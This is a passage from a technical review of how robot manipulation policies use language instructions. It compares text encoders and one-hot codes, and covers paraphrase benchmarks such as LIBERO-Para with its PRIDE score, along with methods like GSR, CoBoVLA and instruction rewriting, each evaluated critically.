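When Chen and colleagues retrained their small policy without the instruction in October 2026, success fell close to chance on LIBERO-Goal but not on RoboTwin 2.0, as described earlier. They explain the difference by what a policy can learn without an instruction. If κ is the task, it learns a mixture:

π(a | s) = Σ_κ π(a | s, κ) · p(κ | s)

The second factor is the probability of each task given what the camera and joint sensors show. It is about 0.1 for every task in LIBERO-Goal, and close to 1 for one task in each RoboTwin 2.0 scene.

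The team confirmed this with a small classifier that predicted the task from the policy's visual features at the start of each trial. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 8.6% on LIBERO-Goal and 99.96% on the ordinary RoboTwin scenes.

Removing the instruction raised success on RoboTwin from 75.78% to 78.50% in ordinary scenes and from 73.36% to 76.06% in scenes with randomised backgrounds and clutter. Each figure covers 5,000 trials, so random variation between trials alone is unlikely to explain the gains. The results are good evidence that language was unnecessary, but only weak evidence that it does harm, because the team trained each version only once and the two settings seem to test the same trained policy.

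On the other three LIBERO suites, removing the instruction lowered performance by at most 11.2 points. LIBERO compared encoders on one of these suites, LIBERO-Long. A policy that can usually recognise the task from the scene has little to gain from a better description of it. LIBERO-Goal would have been a better choice, although the reuse of training sentences would still have been a problem.

The small loss on those suites is consistent with MINERVA's near-total failure when it received wrong numbers on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Long, because the policies were trained differently. A policy trained without instructions has to learn to recognise the task from the scene, whereas one that always receives a reliable label can learn to depend on it even when the scene would have been enough. Retraining without the instruction therefore tests whether a policy needs it, and swapping the instruction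 at test time tests whether the policy has learned to use it.

A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of encoder can matter on LIBERO after all. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, trained LIBERO policies on top of frozen image encoders that come with a text encoder of their own, as CLIP does. They compared that matching text encoder with BERT, scaling its vectors to the same average length as BERT's. These are averages over the four image encoders they tested both ways:

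| Suite | Instruction through BERT | Instruction through the matching text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.5% | 87.9% |
| LIBERO-Long | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 92.0% | 89.7% |

All four image encoders did better overall with their own text encoder, by 2.1 to 4.2 points. The ALPS team points to the multi-step instructions of LIBERO-Long, but the average gain was larger on LIBERO-Goal, where the policy depends most on the instruction. Matching encoders probably help because joint pretraining has already linked words to visual features, so the policy doesn't have to learn from 50 demonstrations per task which part of the image "stove" refers to. Neither BERT's vectors nor task numbers have this link.

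The text encoder can therefore help with familiar sentences too, if it makes the task easier to learn. The evidence is fairly thin, since C-RADIOv3, one of the four image encoders, lost 10.9 points on LIBERO-Object with its own text encoder. ALPS, though, gained an average of 3.1 points over three training runs per suite.

### DEM: nine language inputs in one policy

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison so far in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*. They cite MINERVA's result as a reason why similar scores on LIBERO are weak evidence of which method is better, and use RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, instead. Their 18 tasks include moving objects, opening and closing doors and drawers, turning a knob and pressing buttons.

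The DEM policy has separate encoders for images and text. The text encoder stays frozen and produces one vector per token. The part that generates actions uses cross-attention to combine these vectors with 512 visual tokens from two cameras and one token for the arm's state.

The dataset has 500 demonstrations and one instruction per task. Sun and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 write 50 paraphrases of each instruction and drew one at random for each training episode. They tested the policy on ten other paraphrases per task, with kitchen layouts and object positions that were not in the demonstrations. The policy never receives a test sentence during training, which avoids the main weakness of LIBERO's comparison.

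They trained the policy once with each language input and tested it in 100 trials per task:

| Language input | Parameters in the encoder | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% |
| One-hot code | – | 37.4% |
| T5-base | 110 million | 44.5% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 47.8% |
| mmBERT-base | 307 million | 50.6% |
| Language model from Qwen3-VL | 1.7 billion | 54.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6 billion | 55.0% |
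| NeoBERT, fine-tuned | 222 million | 55.1% |
| NeoBERT, frozen | 222 million | 55.6% |

With 1,800 trials per version, the standard error of each average is about 1.2 points, so the top four results are too close to rank. The 11-point gap between T5 and frozen NeoBERT is much larger than that error, though nobody knows how much a second training run would have changed either figure.

The instruction mattered in these kitchens. Without it, the policy did one of the tasks the scene allowed, more or less at random. Assuming it was as skilled as the NeoBERT version at whatever it attempted, it chose the right task about one time in five.

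A newer encoder helped more than a bigger one. NeoBERT, a BERT-style model from 2025, did as well as language models about eight and twelve times its size. Fine-tuning it made no measurable difference, whereas fine-tuning the image encoder raised success from 32.6% to 55.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the instructions being short and in ordinary English, while the kitchen, the gripper and the objects look different from the pretraining images. This is some evidence against Mees and colleagues' expectation that fine-tuning the text encoder would help, but DEM's tasks don't test the colour words they had in mind.

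The team also fine-tuned two large VLAs on the same demonstrations and paraphrases. DEM succeeded in 55.6% of trials, compared with 56.9% for GR00T N1.7 and 54.6% for π₀.₅. On a real robot with three furniture assembly tasks, DEM scored 66.0%, GR00T N1.7 68.0% and π₀.₅ 63.3%. Both VLAs have at least three billion parameters and process the instruction together with the images at every step. DEM encodes the instruction once and reuses the result, so it takes 6.1 milliseconds per call, compared with 52 for GR00T N1.7 and 103 for π₀.₅. These results show that a policy with a frozen text encoder can match the VLAs on these tasks, but they don't isolate the benefit of processing images and text together, because the VLAs differ from DEM in nearly every component.

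All of these results come from tests on tasks that also appear in the demonstrations. No instruction involves a new object, action or combination of the two. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that joint pretraining on images and text may be most valuable for instructions that do.

### Why did the one-hot code do so badly?

A one-hot code scored 18 points below NeoBERT and 7 points below the weakest text encoder. This is surprising because the code identifies each of the 18 tasks perfectly, without the errors a text encoder can make on paraphrases, so one would expect it to set the upper limit for this policy.

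The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(attempts the right task) × P(completes it, having attempted it)

With a one-hot code, the policy either often ignored the code and attempted the wrong task, or attempted the right task but performed it less well. Counting the tasks it attempted in failed trials would show which happened, but Sun and colleagues report only success. They note that text outperforms the one-hot code and say that the text encoders can identify the task from unfamiliar paraphrases. That explains why text can do nearly as well as a perfect label, but not why it does better.

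Text instructions could work better than a label if they contained details the label left out, such as which object to pick up. That seems unlikely here, because the dataset has only one instruction per task and the paraphrases were assigned at random.

One-hot codes can work well as task representations. In BC-Z, they did about as well as sentences on the training tasks, and MINERVA reached 95% on LIBERO using only labels. However, MINERVA used the label to scale and shift features throughout its image network as well as to guide the actions. In DEM, the language input reaches the policy only through cross-attention, which it shares with 512 visual tokens. If all tokens start with equal attention, a ten-token instruction gets about 1.9% of the total, while a one-hot code entered as a single token gets about 0.2%. Training can correct this, but the policy may first learn visual cues that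 make the code seem less useful.

Chen and colleagues found that an instruction can lose its influence in a similar way. When they passed all 256 visual tokens per camera to their policy, swapping the instruction changed the visual features by only 5.4%. When the instruction helped select 48 tokens instead, the same swap changed the features by 49.7%, and success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 55.8% to 95.8%. In another version, a classifier could identify the LIBERO-Goal task from the visual features 99.9% of the time, yet the policy succeeded only 33.6% of the time. A network can evidently encode which task it was given without using that information well, and the same may have happened with DEM's one-hot code.

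The norm of the input vector could also have mattered. A one-hot code has norm 1, while a text encoder's hidden states can have much larger norms, so the code may have had a weaker effect at the start of training. The ALPS team removed this difference by scaling its text vectors to the norm of BERT's, but Sun and colleagues don't mention doing the same for the code.

Another possibility is that the paraphrases acted like noise. BC-Z had to add random noise to the task embedding before its policy would use the embedding properly. In DEM, each task's text embedding varied between 50 versions, while its one-hot code stayed the same. Giving each task 50 different codes, or adding noise to a single code, would test this.

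Finally, text embeddings may have helped the policy share what it learned between related tasks. For example, several of the 18 tasks involve doors, and their instructions use similar words. This would be a benefit of task geometry, and it is the explanation that best supports using a pretrained encoder. A simple test would be to give each task a fixed random vector for every token, with the same number of tokens and the same length as NeoBERT's output. If that scored about 55%, the advantage of text would come from the form of the input. If it stayed near 37%, the relations between the embeddings would be a much more likely cause.

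Another possibility is that the one-hot version had a bad training run. An 18-point gap would be large for a bad run to cause, since MINERVA's three runs differed by about two points, but LIBERO and RoboCasa may not be equally sensitive to the random seed.

Ren and colleagues' experiments with DISC show that success can depend heavily on the network that receives the text. They trained eight policies of about 30 million parameters on LIBERO-90, all with the same frozen T5-small text encoder, and success ranged from 40.1% to 94.3%. Two of the policies were versions of Diffusion Policy, a common robot learning method. The one that received the instruction through FiLM scored 75.2%, and the one that used cross-attention scored 40.1%. The two versions also differed in the rest of their architecture and scored about the same on Meta-World, so cross-attention did not necessarily cause the gap.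 Still, these differences are far larger than the 11 points between the best and worst text encoders in DEM.

The unexplained gap also makes DEM's ranking of encoders harder to interpret. NeoBERT may have scored 8 points more than BERT because it handled the new paraphrases better, which would fit TeNet's finding that LLaMA handled the hardest paraphrases better than BERT. But if the form of the input can lower a perfect label's score by 18 points, it might also explain an 8-point difference between two text encoders. Testing each trained policy on the 50 training paraphrases as well would help to separate these explanations. If BERT fell behind NeoBERT only on the new paraphrases, the difference would come from how well each encoder handles new wording, but if BERT was already 8 points behind on the training paraphrases, there would be another cause.

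## LIBERO-Para: the same task in other words

Sun and colleagues tested DEM on new paraphrases after training it on 50 other wordings of each task. Most policies fine-tuned on LIBERO have trained on only one wording per task. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) measures how much worse these policies perform when a familiar task is worded in a new way.

They kept the ten tasks, the scenes and the success criteria of LIBERO-Goal and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite only the instructions. The result is 4,092 paraphrases, of which 870 change how the action is expressed, 259 change how an object is named or described, and 2,963 change both. These are some versions of "Turn on the stove":

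| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Object, with an added word | "Turn on the gas stove" |
| Object, with a synonym | "Turn on the cooktop" |
| Action, with a synonym | "Fire up the stove" |
| Action, with a new sentence structure | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Action, as an indirect request | "Could you turn on the stove?" |
| Action, as a hint | "The stove is still off" |

Fifteen people checked a sample of 205 paraphrases. A majority accepted 204 as requests for the same behaviour, and at least twelve of the fifteen accepted 183. They disagreed mostly about suggestions, statements and other indirect forms. "The stove is still off" could be just a remark, so a robot that does nothing has not clearly made a mistake.

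### The PRIDE score

A plain success rate counts "Carefully turn on the stove" as much as "Is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues therefore propose PRIDE, which gives more weight to paraphrases that are further from the original. The distance has two parts. Keyword similarity, S_K, takes each content word in the original, finds the most similar word in the paraphrase by the cosine similarity of their Sentence-BERT vectors, and averages the results. Structural similarity, S_T, compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences:

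S_T = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (total number of nodes in both trees)

The paraphrase distance and the score are then

PD = 1 − ½(S_K + S_T)

PRIDE = 100 · Σᵢ yᵢ PDᵢ / Σᵢ PDᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the policy succeeds on paraphrase i and 0 if it fails. Here are three of the paper's examples:

| Paraphrase of "Turn on the stove" | 1 − S_K | 1 − S_T | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "carefully turn on the stove" | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
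| "turn on the range" | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| "Is the range hot yet?" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A policy that succeeded on the first two and failed on the third would have a success rate of 67% but a PRIDE score of 39.

The weights are somewhat noisy. "Turn on the range" has the same grammar as "Turn on the stove", so its structural distance should be zero. It is 0.38, which suggests that the software parsed the two sentences differently. Still, success fell as the distance rose for all seven policies that Kim and colleagues tested.

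### Seven policies and one name per object

The seven policies have between 0.6 and 7.5 billion parameters. All are VLAs, and none trained on the paraphrases.

| Policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | Drop in points | PRIDE | Failures far from the usual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 69.2 | 92.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 65.4 | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 58.8 | 95.5% |
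| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 56.3 | 90.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 52.7 | 86.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 36.1 | 92.2% |
| π₀.₅, only the action network fine-tuned | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 32.0 | 79.5% |

The version of π₀.₅ with a frozen pretrained model did worse on the canonical instructions than the unfrozen version, and its performance dropped more when the wording changed. VLA-Adapter, which also leaves its pretrained model almost untouched, had the largest drop of all. A frozen encoder keeps whatever similarity it had between "stove" and "cooktop", but the action network on top of it was trained only on the features for "stove".

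Renaming objects lowered success the most. Success was between 19.8 and 51.0 points lower on paraphrases that replaced an object's name than on those that kept it. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, fell from 90.0% to 41.7%. Training it on four times as many tasks did not narrow the gap, presumably because the extra tasks did not supply other names for objects such as the stove, which is always called "the stove" in LIBERO-Goal.

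Changes to the action mattered less unless they made the request indirect. Average success fell to about 48% when the request was phrased as a question or hint. Kim and colleagues point out that each object on the table allows only a few actions. A policy that recognises "stove" can often guess the action, so the benchmark tests nouns more strictly than verbs.

To find out how the robots failed, the team averaged the arm's paths in successful trials of each task and measured how far each failed trial strayed from that average. They counted a failure as an execution error if it strayed no further than the most distant successful trial. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures strayed further, and the team attributes these to choosing the wrong course of action. The method probably overstates that share, because an arm that reaches for the right bowl, drops it and then moves around until time runs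 out also ends up far from the average path. A distant path also doesn't show that the arm was carrying out some other task.

### Where VLA-Adapter loses the task

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026), Yin and Zhang tried to locate the fault inside three VLAs, two of which Kim and colleagues had also tested. Their main case is VLA-Adapter, which passes the camera images and the instruction together through Qwen, a pretrained model. A separate action network of 24 blocks then turns the resulting features into movements.

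They first compared the policy's predicted actions for a paraphrase with its predictions for all ten canonical instructions, using the same camera image each time. The closest match was the correct task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA (a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters) and 94.1% for π₀.₅, compared with 10% by chance. Yin and Zhang conclude that the policies retain the correct task internally. That is true on average, but for about a third of the paraphrases, VLA-Adapter's first movements were closest to those for another task. This is close to the share of trials it failed.

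Next they ran VLA-Adapter on a paraphrase and replaced the Qwen features entering the last action block with those from the canonical instruction. The swap removed 96.8% of the difference between the actions predicted for the two wordings and raised success from 60% to 96%. Features from a different task pushed the actions towards that task, so the last block is where the instruction determines the arm's actions. No single layer has this role in SmolVLA or π₀.₅, where swapping one layer's features removed at most 10.5% and 31.3% of the difference, respectively.

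Yin and Zhang also take the jump to 96% as proof that the paraphrase's own features still identified the task. It can't prove that, because the swap replaced those features with ones from another run that already identified the task. Another of their experiments is better evidence. They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which the features of paraphrases consistently differ from those of canonical instructions, then deleted those directions from the features for the other two tasks. This adds no information about the task, yet it roughly halved the difference in actions and raised success from 55% to 90%. Deleting 32 random directions left the difference in actions unchanged. The success rates come from only 20 trials, but they fit the idea that rewording an instruction and changing the task move the features in largely separate directions, and that the action network never learned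 to ignore the effect of rewording because it was trained on one wording per task.

The camera image makes the problem worse. Qwen processes the image and the instruction together, so its features for the same sentence also change with the scene. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image, while the policy still received the real one through its main visual route, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.82% to 61.58%.

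### Adding T5, and taking the old instruction away

Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), encodes the instruction separately with a frozen T5. Qwen still processes the images but receives the fixed sentence "perform the task" in place of the instruction. The action network trains from scratch on the T5 vectors, using only canonical instructions.

| Policy | Text given to the original model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para |
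|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | instruction | 98.2% | 46.82% |
| VLA-Adapter with T5 | instruction | 97.0% | 47.31% |
| VLA-Adapter with T5 (GSR) | "perform the task" | 98.0% | 70.94% |
| SmolVLA | instruction | 72.0% | 4.47% |
| SmolVLA with T5, added late | instruction | 76.0% | 13.49% |
| SmolVLA with T5, added early (GSR) | "perform the task" | 78.0% | 49.12% |
| π₀.₅ | instruction | 93.0% | 73.60% |
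| π₀.₅ with T5 (GSR) | instruction | 91.0% | 75.59% |

Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter had almost no effect until the original instruction was removed. To find out why, Yin and Zhang gave the two text inputs conflicting instructions. With the wrong instruction in Qwen and the right one in T5, success fell from 47.31% to 5.11%. When they swapped the two, success was 44.0%. The two inputs had always agreed during training, so the action network could have relied on either. It learned to rely on Qwen, so a better text embedding from T5 made little difference.

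The same test shows that π₀.₅ did not rely mainly on T5 either. Success was 2.88% when the original input was wrong and 74.0% when the input to T5 was wrong. Yin and Zhang kept the original instruction in π₀.₅ because it already handled paraphrases well, so the gain from 73.60% to 75.59% is weak evidence about the effect of encoding text separately. They also trained each version with a single random seed. They report a PRIDE score of 70.4 for this policy, the highest at the time, but none for their own π₀.₅ without T5, so T5's contribution to the score is unknown.

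SmolVLA improved the most, from 13.49% to 49.12%, but was still the weakest model. Yin and Zhang attribute the gain to inserting T5's vectors early, where they can interact with the image. But the early version also received the neutral sentence, which the late version did not, and the neutral sentence alone raised VLA-Adapter's score by 24 points.

They also tested VLA-Adapter on a real robot with four objects and six tasks. The original policy never succeeded, even with canonical instructions, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of rewording. With GSR, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases as mild as "grasp" for "pick up". It learned three of the tasks and failed the other three in every trial. The entire drop in success came from the paraphrase "the cube that is leftmost".

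### ParaVLA's ten sentences

Yin and Zhang then built ParaVLA, a policy with 0.33 billion parameters that encodes the instruction with a frozen T5 and the images with a separate encoder, and combines the two only in the action network. It succeeded in 92% of trials with canonical instructions and 91% with paraphrases, so they describe it as having "near-perfect robustness to instruction rewording".

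That comparison uses one handwritten paraphrase per task. Nearly all ten keep the objects' names, as in "lay the bowl down onto the plate", so they rarely test renamed objects, the change that hurts policies most. On the full LIBERO-Para benchmark, ParaVLA scored 72.51%, about 20 points below its canonical result. The ten sentences were easier for the other policies too, with π₀.₅ scoring 90% on them and 73.60% on LIBERO-Para.

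For such a small policy, 72.51% is still impressive, since it is about level with the much larger π₀.₅ and ParaVLA had no paraphrases in training. The choice of text encoder seems to have mattered. When Yin and Zhang replaced T5 with the language part of SmolVLA's pretrained model, success on the ten paraphrases fell from 91% to 41%, while success on the canonical instructions fell only to 85%. If the replacement also received only text, as the rest of the design implies, encoding the instruction separately from the camera image is not enough to make a policy robust to paraphrase. The encoder also has to give paraphrases similar embeddings, or at least embeddings that differ only in ways the action network ignores.

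### CoBoVLA and the sideboard

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, November 2026) goes further and lets only a few codes pass from language to control. A text encoder with 38 million parameters maps each step of an instruction to six codes, each chosen from the same list of 32. A planner combines these codes with the camera images to choose a sequence of motion codes, and a third network, which never receives the instruction, turns those into movements. If two instructions map to the same codes, the difference in wording cannot affect the robot's movements.

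Unlike GSR, this system trained on paraphrases. A language model wrote 27,222 of them, including more than 100 for each of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions. Arora and colleagues removed the 74 that exactly matched a LIBERO-Para sentence, so the test wordings were new, but the policy had trained on many other paraphrases of the same tasks.

CoBoVLA succeeded on 91.4% of canonical trials and 81.1% of the paraphrases. Because the codes are readable, the team could separate misunderstandings from clumsy execution:

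| Codes that the text encoder produced | Paraphrases | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own codes | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| Any others | 633 | 27.2% |
| – those of another LIBERO-Goal task | 181 | 0.0% |
| – those of no LIBERO-Goal task | 417 | 32.9% |
| – the right codes plus a second step nobody asked for | 35 | 100.0% |

With the right codes, the policy did as well as it does with canonical instructions, so the text encoder caused nearly all of the drop in performance from rewording. This result is more direct evidence than the distance between paths. In 175 of the 181 cases where the encoder produced another task's codes, the planner followed that task's sequence of motions. Many of these cases came from replacing one word. Of the 34 paraphrases that used "the sideboard" instead of "the cabinet" in the instruction for the bowl on top of it, 32 received the codes for putting the bowl on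 the plate.

As the sideboard example shows, a discrete code corrects small drifts in an embedding by rounding it back to the correct code. If the embedding drifts too far, it rounds to a different code, and the robot does the wrong thing without hesitating. An operator can at least see the mistake in the codes before the arm moves.

Arora and colleagues also trained a planner on the vectors before rounding. The discrete version scored higher on both a sample of 200 paraphrases (77% to 65.5%) and the canonical instructions (93% to 82%). Both versions scored about 16 points lower on the paraphrases, so discrete codes apparently improved the policy without making it less sensitive to wording.

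They did let the policy handle sentences that ask for two tasks in a row, which no demonstration contained. The encoder found both steps in the right order for 138 of 160 sentences, and the robot completed both for 78. Between steps, a script returned the robot to its starting pose. Many failures came after the first step had changed the scene. In two of the task pairs, the arm usually knocked shut the drawer it had just opened.

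### Which score is the highest?

In September, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) reported in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* a success rate of 82.24% on LIBERO-Para for UnifoLM-VLA-0, a VLA with 8.9 billion parameters. They ran the released versions of six policies and trained none of them on paraphrases. Arora and colleagues later described a lower rate, 81.1%, as the highest reported on LIBERO-Para.

| Policy | Four standard LIBERO suites | LIBERO-Para |
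|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.92% | 82.24% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.10% | 75.73% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.88% | 74.26% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.52% | 71.33% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.63% | 70.50% |
| FastWAM | 96.55% | 51.16% |

Neither policy can be ranked first with confidence. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs over all 4,092 paraphrases, while Arora and colleagues ran each paraphrase once, in their own simulator setup. Wang and colleagues also label the UnifoLM-VLA-0 result a "near-reproduction", meaning they do not consider it fit for strict rankings. Repeated tests can agree closely, as they did for π₀.₅ (71.33% here, 71.4% from Kim and colleagues), but a different setup can change a score by far more than one point. SmolVLA scored 92% on canonical instructions in Yin and Zhang's tests and 83% in Arora and colleagues', although both used the same starting states.

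Some versions of the LIBERO software read the instruction from a different field, which rewords five of the ten tasks, for example as "open the middle layer of the drawer". On those five tasks, this accidental paraphrase cut CoBoVLA's successes from 46 out of 50 to 28, a larger drop than on LIBERO-Para.

The ranking also depends on the kind of rewording. When Wang and colleagues ran the language part of LIBERO-Plus, Cosmos Policy came second of the six with 89.07%, but it came fifth on LIBERO-Para.

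### One phrase at a time

Averages over thousands of paraphrases hide how abrupt the failures can be. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for pairs of instructions that differ by a single edit but lead to very different results. π₀.₅ turned on a simulated stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 points. π₀ put an eggplant on a sponge 69% of the time when the instruction described the eggplant as purple and 8% when it left out the colour. Writing "pepsi" without its capital letter raised the success rate by 44 points. The meaning is the same either way, so the difference probably comes from how the model splits words into tokens.

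These are extreme cases, chosen after a search. For π₀.₅, Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of wordings and counted any statistically significant difference of at least 18 points as a swing. They found swings in 44% of pairs on tasks from the fine-tuning data and 5% on other tasks. Since they did not correct for the number of comparisons, 5% is about what chance would produce. The policy seems to depend on exact phrases mainly where it has memorized them.

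Their remedy changes the instruction without changing the policy. They measured how well the policy performed with many wordings of a few tasks, then had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before each trial, another language model rewrites the user's request according to the rules.

On ten tasks that π₀.₅ had trained on, this rewriting raised success with naturally worded requests from 93.6% to 97.8%. Changing "hot plate" or "burner" back to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the few requests that used those words. On ten tasks outside the fine-tuning data, the rules made no difference. For π₀, which is much weaker on the simulated tasks tested, success on requests written by ordinary people rose from 23% to about 28%. None of the tasks in either test had been used to develop the rules. Rewriting takes from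 a few seconds to about 20 seconds, depending on the model, but happens only once per request.

This solution moves the work of understanding language from the policy to a model that is good at it. But adding "purple" raised the score on one eggplant task by 61 points and lowered it by 30 on another, so no fixed rule suits both. If the possible tasks are known in advance, a simpler method is to replace each request with the nearest training instruction. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this on LIBERO-Para, where there are only ten instructions to choose from. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested the matching step on LIBERO-Spatial and found that it picked the wrong instruction for a quarter of the sentences whose structure had been changed.

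Li and colleagues also tried averaging over paraphrases, giving OpenVLA three at every step and carrying out whichever action was closest to the others. OpenVLA succeeded 53.2% of the time this way, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase and 85.6% for the canonical instruction. Averaging cancels errors that differ between paraphrases, but the errors here were mostly in the same direction.

### What still needs paraphrase data

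Yin and Zhang argue that the fault is architectural and collecting more wordings is an inefficient way to fix it. Their results on VLA-Adapter do show that much of the loss can be repaired without any paraphrases. They don't break the gain down by type of rewording, but we can calculate a minimum success rate for the hardest type, which replaces at least one object's name. LIBERO-Para has 2,127 paraphrases of this type and 1,965 that keep the objects' names. Even if GSR had succeeded on every paraphrase that keeps the names, it would have needed to succeed on 44% of the rest to reach 70.94% overall.

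| Policy | Paraphrases in training | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | none | 66% | 29% |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | none | not reported | at least 44% |
| CoBoVLA | over 100 per task | 88% | 75% |

A frozen T5 therefore helps with unfamiliar names too, presumably because its vectors for "cooktop" and "stove" are already fairly close. Separate encoding lets the policy use that similarity without interference from the camera image or from features whose exact values it has learned to rely on too heavily. It cannot add a connection that the text encoder lacks. CoBoVLA's higher score on replaced names suggests that paraphrase data adds some of the missing connections, but the two policies differ in almost everything else, and Arora and colleagues did not train a version without paraphrases.

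Paraphrase data alone has had mixed results. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on the same 27,222 sentences, its success rate rose from 8% to 36.5% on a sample of LIBERO-Para but fell from 83% to 67% on canonical instructions. CoBoVLA scored 78.5% on that sample. Without paraphrase data, GSR had brought SmolVLA to 49.12% on the full benchmark. For this small model, changing how the instruction enters the model seems to have worked better than adding paraphrases.

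Li and colleagues had much more success with OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, replacing the ten tasks' instructions with 210 paraphrases. They gave a control version the same extra training with the original instructions.

| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial | Canonical instruction | Paraphrases used in training | New paraphrases |
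|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original wording | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control rules out extra practice as the cause, and the last column shows that the benefit carried over to new sentences. On LIBERO-Goal, the same training reduced the performance drop on paraphrased instructions from 36.8 points to 4.0. No separate text encoder was necessary. But all of these paraphrases kept the objects' names, and the new ones differed mainly in polite phrases and filler, so they were an easier test than LIBERO-Para. Li and colleagues' paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 10.4 points, while Kim and colleagues' lowered it by 33.2.

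Training on paraphrases doesn't remove every weakness either. The version of π₀ that Watts and Cui tested had already been trained on reworded instructions, and its results still swung by up to 61 points.

A policy could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction, and it would still pass a paraphrase test wherever the scene alone shows which task is intended. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA an instruction that named a different task from the same suite. It completed the scene's original task in 2.4% of trials before the extra training and 2.8% afterwards, so it was still responding to the instruction.

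## Asking for a different object in the same scene

When Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA mismatched instructions, it rarely carried on with the scene's usual task. But a policy can drop the usual task without doing the new one. A more direct test of whether the instruction controls behaviour is to name another object that the robot can see and reach, and record which object it goes for. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Encoded but Not in Control* on two VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. A world-action model is a robot policy that learns to predict future camera images as well as actions.

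All four process the instruction inside a much larger network, so their results apply to standalone text encoders only by analogy. A frozen encoder that never receives the camera image gives "milk" the same vector in every scene, but the network that uses the vector can still learn to ignore it, so part of the problem could occur in either design.

### Milk instead of ketchup

LIBERO-Object has ten scenes, each with a basket and six groceries. All the demonstrations for a scene have the same instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Jiang and colleagues changed only the name of the object, for example from "ketchup" to "milk", and kept the scene and the arm's starting position the same. Each of the ten groceries is the target in one scene's demonstrations, so the policies had already trained on picking up the milk with this exact instruction, but in a different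 scene. Unfamiliar wording, which caused the failures on LIBERO-Para, therefore can't explain failures here.

The team also tested the two VLAs on a real robot, in six scenes with six objects each. They counted an attempt when the arm committed to approaching or handling an object, and a success when it completed the task.

| Policy | Setting | Attempts on usual object | Attempts on requested object | Successes with usual object | Successes with requested object |
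|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π₀.₅ | Real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |

A robot choosing at random among six objects would go for the requested one 17% of the time. Every policy did worse, because the arm reliably went for the object it had trained on in that scene.

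In simulation, π₀.₅ could handle the requested object, completing the task in 88% of its attempts on that object and 80% of its attempts on the usual one. On the real robot, the rates were 54% and 92%, although it made few attempts on the requested object.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 alternative tasks in LIBERO scenes. In the ten tasks with a different target object, π₀.₅'s gripper touched that object in 11.4% of trials, close to the 13.0% above. The problem was less severe in other scenes. In scenes taken from LIBERO-Spatial, π₀ touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials, compared with 6.0% on those ten tasks.

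They then removed the usual object from the LIBERO-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions. Averaged over three VLAs, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore often find and handle the requested object, but they did so much less often when the usual one was present.

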